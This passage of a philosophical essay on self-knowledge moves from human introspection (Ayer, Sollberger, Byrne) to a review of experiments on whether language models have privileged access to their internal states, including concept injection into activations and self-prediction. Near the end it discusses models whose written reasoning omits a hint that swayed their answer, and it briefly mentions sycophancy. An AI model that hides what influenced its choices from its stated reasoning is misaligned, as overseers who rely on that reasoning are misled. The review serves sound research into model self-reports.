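Reverse asymmetry would be hard to combine with an interpretive account of self-knowledge. On Carruthers's theory, Anna learns what she thinks largely by hearing what she says to herself. If she can know directly what Ben believes by hearing his words, it is unclear why she couldn't know directly what she believes by hearing her own inner speech. Someone who accepts Burge's view of conversation and Carruthers's view of inner speech should probably conclude that both kinds of knowledge can be direct. So the argument that people know themselves by interpretation doesn't show that they know themselves indirectly unless understanding speech involves inference.

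### Whether the asymmetry is an accident

Defenders of the asymmetry thesis have often thought that the asymmetry is necessary. Anna could have watched the Battle of Hastings if she had been born earlier, but Ayer pointed out that it is no accident that she isn't somebody else. He also wrote that telepathy would be "no better than the telephone" as a way around this, because if Anna came to share Ben's experiences, they would be *her* experiences, and she would still have to work out that he was having them too.

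Michael Sollberger argues that the asymmetry is at best contingent. He accepts that people can't in fact know other minds in the way they know much of their own. But he sees no obvious contradiction in a person introspecting someone else's mind, so he thinks philosophers who rule this out on conceptual grounds should reconsider.

His case looks particularly strong for belief. Suppose Nichols and Stich are right about the monitoring mechanism, and a surgeon could run a wire from Ben's belief box to Anna's brain. A second mechanism copies his representation "The shop is shut", embeds it in the frame "Ben believes that ___", and puts the result in her belief box. Anna now believes that Ben thinks the shop is shut, though she may think it is open. She doesn't have to share his belief, so Ayer's objection about sharing experiences doesn't apply.

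Hyslop also objects that even if Anna were plugged into somebody's mind, she would need a guarantee that the state she had detected belonged to someone else. As he puts it, the state would have to come with a sort of label. In this example the mechanism provides one by adding Ben's name. Hyslop could answer that the wire might have been connected to the neighbour by mistake, so the label is no guarantee. But the labels in one's own case may not be guaranteed either. The woman with schizophrenia who thinks that her neighbour has put a thought into her head knows what the thought is but is wrong about whose it is. If Anna can know her own beliefs directly through a mechanism that is merely reliable, it is hard to see why she couldn't know Ben's in the same way.

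Sollberger thinks his conclusion strengthens the position of those who rely on analogy. This is probably because critics have called the conclusion drawn from analogy impossible to check even in principle. If someone could check it with a wire, Anna is no worse off than a scientist whose hypothesis nobody can test yet.

An inferentialist would describe the surgery differently, because she thinks people normally have no introspective access even to their own beliefs. She could still ask what would happen if the wire carried Ben's inner speech. Anna would hear "must get to the shop before six" as he thought it, and would have to interpret the words, as he does. She would have most of his evidence, except some of his memories and feelings. If inferentialism is true, the asymmetry for belief is contingent in a fairly ordinary way, because it depends on who can hear a person's inner speech.

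### Pain and experience

These results depend on the claim that people infer their own beliefs, and few inferentialists say the same about pain. The first step of the traditional argument therefore still looks true when it is about pain rather than belief. Anna knows directly that her tooth hurts, but she can't know directly that Ben's does.

For pain, someone who argues from analogy still starts from her own pain, which she knows directly, and still faces the objection that she is generalising from one person. Someone who argues from the best explanation still faces Melnyk's difficulty. She can infer that Ben is in a state that burns cause and that makes him pull his hand away, but she can't infer from this alone that it hurts. There is no comparable gap for standing beliefs, because once Anna has worked out what Ben is disposed to say, do and infer about the shop, it isn't clear what else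 there is to his believing that it is shut.

Samuel Guttenplan, whom Wikforss quotes, says that what people believe is easier to see than what they experience. It is natural to think the opposite, since pain shows in people's faces, while a person can believe for fifty years that Napoleon was born in Corsica without showing it. But if Ben touches the oven and jumps back, Anna can tell from what he does next that he believes it is hot. To know what the burn feels like, she has to rely on having been burned herself.

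## Whether language models' reports about their own states rest on privileged access

A language model such as Claude or GPT-4o is a large neural network trained to predict how texts continue. If you ask it what it believes or how sure it is, it usually answers in the first person. The answer might depend on the internal state it describes, or it might just be what people tend to write when asked that question.

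We can ask about a language model, as philosophers ask about Anna, whether its report draws on its internal states or only on evidence that an outsider could use equally well. Researchers are better placed to answer this for models than psychologists are for people, because they can read every number the network calculates and change some of them to see whether the report changes.

### Doing better than an outsider

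In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it correctly describes one of its internal states and that state helps cause the description. The definition requires neither directness nor privileged access.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this definition is too weak (*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*). Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he correctly says that he has a fever, his temperature has caused his report by way of the thermometer. But anyone could have read the thermometer, so he hasn't introspected.

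Under their own definition, a system introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process that is more reliable than any process an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider who recorded the whole network and studied it for long enough might work out almost anything about it. The system's process doesn't have to be very reliable, as long as an outsider who did no more computing would do worse.

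Byrne defines privileged access by comparing a person's beliefs about her own mind with her beliefs about other people's minds, whereas Song and colleagues compare two judges of the same mind. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* also proposes comparing two judges. On its definition, a model has privileged access if its account of itself fits its behaviour better than a second model's account of it does, where the second model has equal resources and can see the first model's inputs and outputs.

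A model that passed such a test might still be inferring its own states. Katherine infers that she wants another child from a pang of envy that only she feels, and a model could likewise infer one internal state from another that outsiders can't easily observe. The test can therefore help show whether a model has an advantage over outsiders, but not whether its knowledge is direct.

### Adding "I believe that"

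Byrne's account of people, applied to language models, implies that accurate reports of belief would not by themselves show that a model introspects. This is not an experimental finding, and it leaves open whether models have beliefs at all.

Suppose a user asks a model whether Napoleon was born in Corsica, and it answers that he was. The user then asks whether it *believes* that he was. The model could answer by following the doxastic schema, the step from "p" to "I believe that p". This would require only the same information about Napoleon and a habit of putting "I believe that" in front of its answer. If the model has beliefs, and its first answer expressed one, the second answer is correct. But the process doesn't detect an internal state, so even ten thousand matching pairs of answers would not be evidence of introspection.

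The schema also seems to fail the third-party test. An outsider can ask the model about Napoleon and conclude, with about the same effort, that it believes whatever it answers. For this reason, Song and colleagues exclude a model that prompts itself and inspects the result. Byrne still thinks the schema gives people peculiar access. Both views can be right, because the outsider in the test is allowed to question the model. Ben can also find out what Anna believes by asking her where Napoleon was born, but unlike Anna, he has to rely on her answer.

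Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, mention Byrne and Carruthers and say that a model could more easily satisfy an inferential account of introspection. They criticize the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own internal states.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They gave a model a prompt, such as the start of a number sequence, and recorded its answer. Separately, they asked it whether its answer to that prompt would be odd or even. They also asked for the second character of its answer, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

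Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They also trained a second model to predict the first, using the same facts about it. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. If the facts contained everything that mattered, GPT-4o should have done as well. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself changed too.

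These results are good evidence that the models have a limited advantage over an outsider. The models did badly at predicting features of long outputs, such as stories. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user suggests.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might make these predictions by simulating itself, working out internally what it would answer and then whether that answer was odd or even. This resembles the transparency method, because the model would answer a question about itself by working on the number sequence. Singh and colleagues accept that such a simulation would give a model privileged access, but point out that it wouldn't require the model to represent any of its own states, which wouldn't surprise an inferentialist like Byrne.

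Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different worry. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama may predict Llama better than GPT-4o does only because it is more like Llama. If self-simulation is the right explanation, this is true but a weak objection, since simulation works best when the simulator is like what it simulates. It is less clear who counts as an outsider, because an exact copy of Llama would presumably predict Llama as well as Llama does. Anyone with the right files can make such a copy, which nobody can do for Anna.

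### Judgements about language

Song, Mahowald and Hu compared models that were nearly identical. They used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. In the first experiment, they took pairs of sentences of which one was grammatical and the other was not, and measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the sentences:

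> direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

A positive result means the model was more likely to produce the first sentence. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If a model can introspect, its answers should track its own probabilities better than they track those of a very similar model.

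On the 294 pairs the researchers analysed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25. Once they allowed for how similar two models were, a model had no advantage in tracking its own probabilities. They found the same in a second experiment, where models chose between two continuations of a text. Some of the texts were strings of random words, which had no correct continuation.

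The experiment controls well for similarity, but its questions may not have been about the model. If someone asks Anna whether a sentence is good English, she will think about English, not about how likely she is to say it. If a model did the same, its answers would show no special link to its own probabilities, even if it could report those probabilities when asked. The result is therefore stronger evidence against treating a model's judgements as a guide to its probabilities, as some linguists do, than against the claim that models can introspect.

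### Guessing the temperature

Comsa and Shanahan's main example concerns a model's temperature setting. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable word, and at a high temperature it often picks less likely ones. The researchers asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low, and they counted a correct answer as introspection in their lightweight sense.

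Song and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for factual, "crazy" or ordinary sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real setting was, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. They seem to have inferred the temperature from the sentence, as any reader could.

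The researchers then asked other models to judge the temperature from the prompt and the sentence. A model judging its own temperature was no more accurate than a different model. But neither did better than chance, so we can't conclude that the other model had a good substitute for introspection. Temperature is also a poor candidate for introspection, because it takes effect only after the network has calculated its probabilities. The experiment refutes one supposed case of introspection but provides little evidence about states inside the network.

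### Inserting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, directly changed the activations in the company's Claude models. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a text. Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words in place of "dust". The difference roughly represents the concept of dust. He then told the models that he might inject a thought, added this difference to their activations in some trials, and asked whether they detected an injected thought.

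A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

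Lindsey found that the injections didn't simply make the model more likely to say yes, since they had no such effect when he asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no. An outsider who saw only the prompt couldn't have told which trials contained an injection, so the successful reports pass the third-party test more clearly than any of the earlier ones.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. People in the choice-blindness studies often defended answers they had never given because the record in front of them was persuasive. Here the written record was the same with and without the injection, so the different response must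 have come from the activations. Still, the injection may just have made "bread" seem less out of place, without the model consulting an earlier intention.

Lindsey requires more of an introspective report than accuracy and an internal cause. Suppose a researcher stimulates the network so that it tends to produce the word "love", and asks what it is thinking about. The network may write "I am thinking about love" only because "love" is now the most likely next word. Lindsey would count this as introspective awareness only if the network had first represented the thought *as* a thought. He admits that he hasn't shown this directly.

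A state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed what a model did and remained detectable in the activations where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could name the state without error. Without such training, the researchers could not get the model to report the state more often than in matched control trials, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

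### Thoughts or anomalies

Singh and colleagues think that in experiments like these, the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and the model must represent its own states, not merely be affected by them.

Singh and colleagues first examine work by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences about moral behaviour into two groups according to a model's activations. After seeing examples, the model could predict a new sentence's group. But the groups largely matched the meaning of the sentences, such as whether someone had behaved badly, which the model could have learned from the text. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups using randomly shuffled labels, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group. In another version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well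 as the model.

A second study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, is supposed to show that models can introspect on their beliefs. It gave models texts that contradicted their stored information, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. The researchers used the model's activations to measure how strongly it represented each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and had the model predict the group. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right in 42 to 54 per cent of cases. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the network's initial representations of the two names, in this example "France" and "Rome", before any processing. The classifiers were right in 50 to 57 per cent of cases and did at least as well as the models in every comparison. An outsider could therefore have predicted the groups as well as the models did without looking inside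 the network.

Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition but faces a different objection, which is that in his trials "someone has altered my activations" was true exactly when "something unusual is happening" was true. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials, called the "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. They couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models this way because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations.

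Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B at first behaved much as Claude had, detecting some injections with few false alarms. But they also often reported an injected thought in the gaslight trials. When the researchers gave the models three options (an injection, a manipulation of the prompt, or neither), Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed when given the three options. Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported any intervention. Singh and colleagues conclude that the successes may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

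This is a strong objection to saying that the models detect interventions, but a weaker one to saying that they introspect, because a model could detect a thought correctly and be wrong about where it came from. The woman with schizophrenia who thinks her neighbour has put a thought into her head still knows which thought it is. Singh and colleagues accept this point. The gaslight prompt was also visible to the models, so they could have identified those trials by reading carefully, without any introspection. Their failure to do so suggests that they had trouble with the task itself.

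In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something has happened but can't reliably identify the injected concept. This finding damages the case for privileged access more than doubts about a thought's origin do, because it concerns the thought's content. If they are right, the models are more like someone who feels that something is on her mind than someone who knows what she is thinking. Opus 4.1 named the concept in its successful trials, so the finding may not extend to the best models Lindsey tested.

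Other work gives some support to Lindsey's interpretation. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the effect persists when researchers remove the injection before asking for the report, so it doesn't depend on an ongoing disturbance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed while varying the activations, and concluded that before models answer, they process information about their internal state and regulate whether to express it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect anomalies also help trained models report signals of their own. If that is right, a model's anomaly detector may be part of a more general mechanism for reporting its states.

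None of this settles whether a model represents its states as its own. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that would print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became large enough. These reports could be very accurate even if the model represented nothing about itself. To tell such a rule from self-monitoring, we need to know how the network produces the report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests checking whether the same computations produce both a model's decision and its report of that decision. This would help rule out reports that are accurate by coincidence. However, a model that simulated itself would presumably pass, and it might never represent its states as states.

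### Controlling an internal state

In neurofeedback experiments, people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score that depends on it, without being told what the score measures. Ji-An and colleagues reported that language models could control their activations in a similar way. But a model that has to produce "morally good" activations can do so by writing something kind, and anyone who reads the examples the model is given can work out that kind text is what's wanted.

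Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed this shortcut by having the model repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave the model a score from 0 to 100, calculated from its activations, and told it to make the score as high as possible. The score rewarded activations associated with, for example, positive feeling in one condition, rewarded the opposite in another, and was random in a third. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 3 8B and 32B.

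In 45 of 120 comparisons, the activations or the models' own descriptions of the sentence differed significantly in the direction the scores rewarded. All the effects were small, and they varied widely between models, with Qwen 3 8B accounting for 19 of the 45 and Qwen 3 32B for 6. With sentences from a collection of film reviews and similar text, the measure of positive feeling rose over the session whichever way the researchers scored it.

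Even the significant results may not show control, because the scores are part of the text. A long run of high scores reads like good news, and could make the activations more positive without the model controlling anything. In the opposite condition, positive activations would earn low scores, which read like bad news. This effect might explain why more than half of the significant results came from the experiments on feeling, though it wouldn't easily explain the others.

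Control over a state would be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a correct report of it. Someone can learn to slow her pulse by watching a dial without being able to say how fast her heart is beating.

### A sense of proprioception

People usually know where their arms are without looking. This sense, proprioception, depends on receptors in the muscles, and other people can check its accuracy. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) argues that researchers should look for something like it in models and keep it separate from introspection.

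Some models divide each layer into many small networks, called experts, and send each word through only a few of them. Geiping trained such models to answer questions like "Which expert did layer 17 rank highest for the word 'cat'?" Ordinary training gives a model no information about this, but researchers can look up the answers. Geiping took the answers from the network's current state at each training step, because the routing changes during training and a model trained on old answers would learn to guess from the text.

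Most of the experiments used a model called LFM2.5-8B-A1B, and others used versions of OLMoE, Qwen 3.6 and GLM-4.7. The models learned to answer many of the questions about routing and which words they had given high probability, but they did not learn to report what share of the work the leading expert had received. Qwen 3.6 has 256 experts in each layer, so it is very unlikely to have succeeded by guessing.

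A model could still have learned which experts usually handle which words. Geiping tested this using near ties, in which tiny rounding differences change the chosen expert while the text stays the same. The models named one of the two experts but couldn't identify which one the network had used, as we would expect if they were predicting the routing from the text, though their access may have been too coarse to distinguish the two. When Geiping forced the routing to change, the models still did better than chance, except when a random expert replaced the top one. Their better-than-chance performance is harder to explain if they relied on the text alone.

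Researchers could apply the third-party test by training a different model on the same answers and checking whether it did as well. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* suggests an experiment of this kind for its own task. But even if Geiping's models did better than the other model, this would show that they can report which part of the network processed a word. That ability, like Anna's knowledge of where her arm is, is not knowledge of a belief.

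### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a question comes with a note suggesting that the answer is B, and a model that would otherwise have chosen C chooses B. In its written reasoning, the model argues for B and never mentions the note.

This would look like the confabulation of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who praised the quality of the stockings on the right and never mentioned the stockings' position. In both cases the explanation is plausible but omits something that affected the choice.

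But the shoppers gave their reasons when asked, after they had already chosen. The model writes its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning may help to produce the answer. Nobody has asked the model what influenced it, so leaving out the hint isn't a false answer to that question. It would be a closer comparison to ask the model afterwards whether the hint had made a difference.

Another difference is that position affected the shoppers without their noticing, whereas the hint is part of the text and the model could repeat it on request. The model may leave the hint out of its stated reasoning because it has no information about the hint's effect, or only because its training favoured reasoning that reads like an independent solution. Confabulation also has to be sincere, and we don't know whether a model can be sincere or insincere about its reasons.

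A study by Dillon Plunkett and others, described by Singh and colleagues, offers a better parallel to the people who accurately described how they had chosen between homes to rent. The researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately, and the researchers took care to rule out guesses based on the input. The reports may have come from information stored during training, not from observing the decision as it happened. But a person who says that she cares most about the size of a home may also be relying on stored information.
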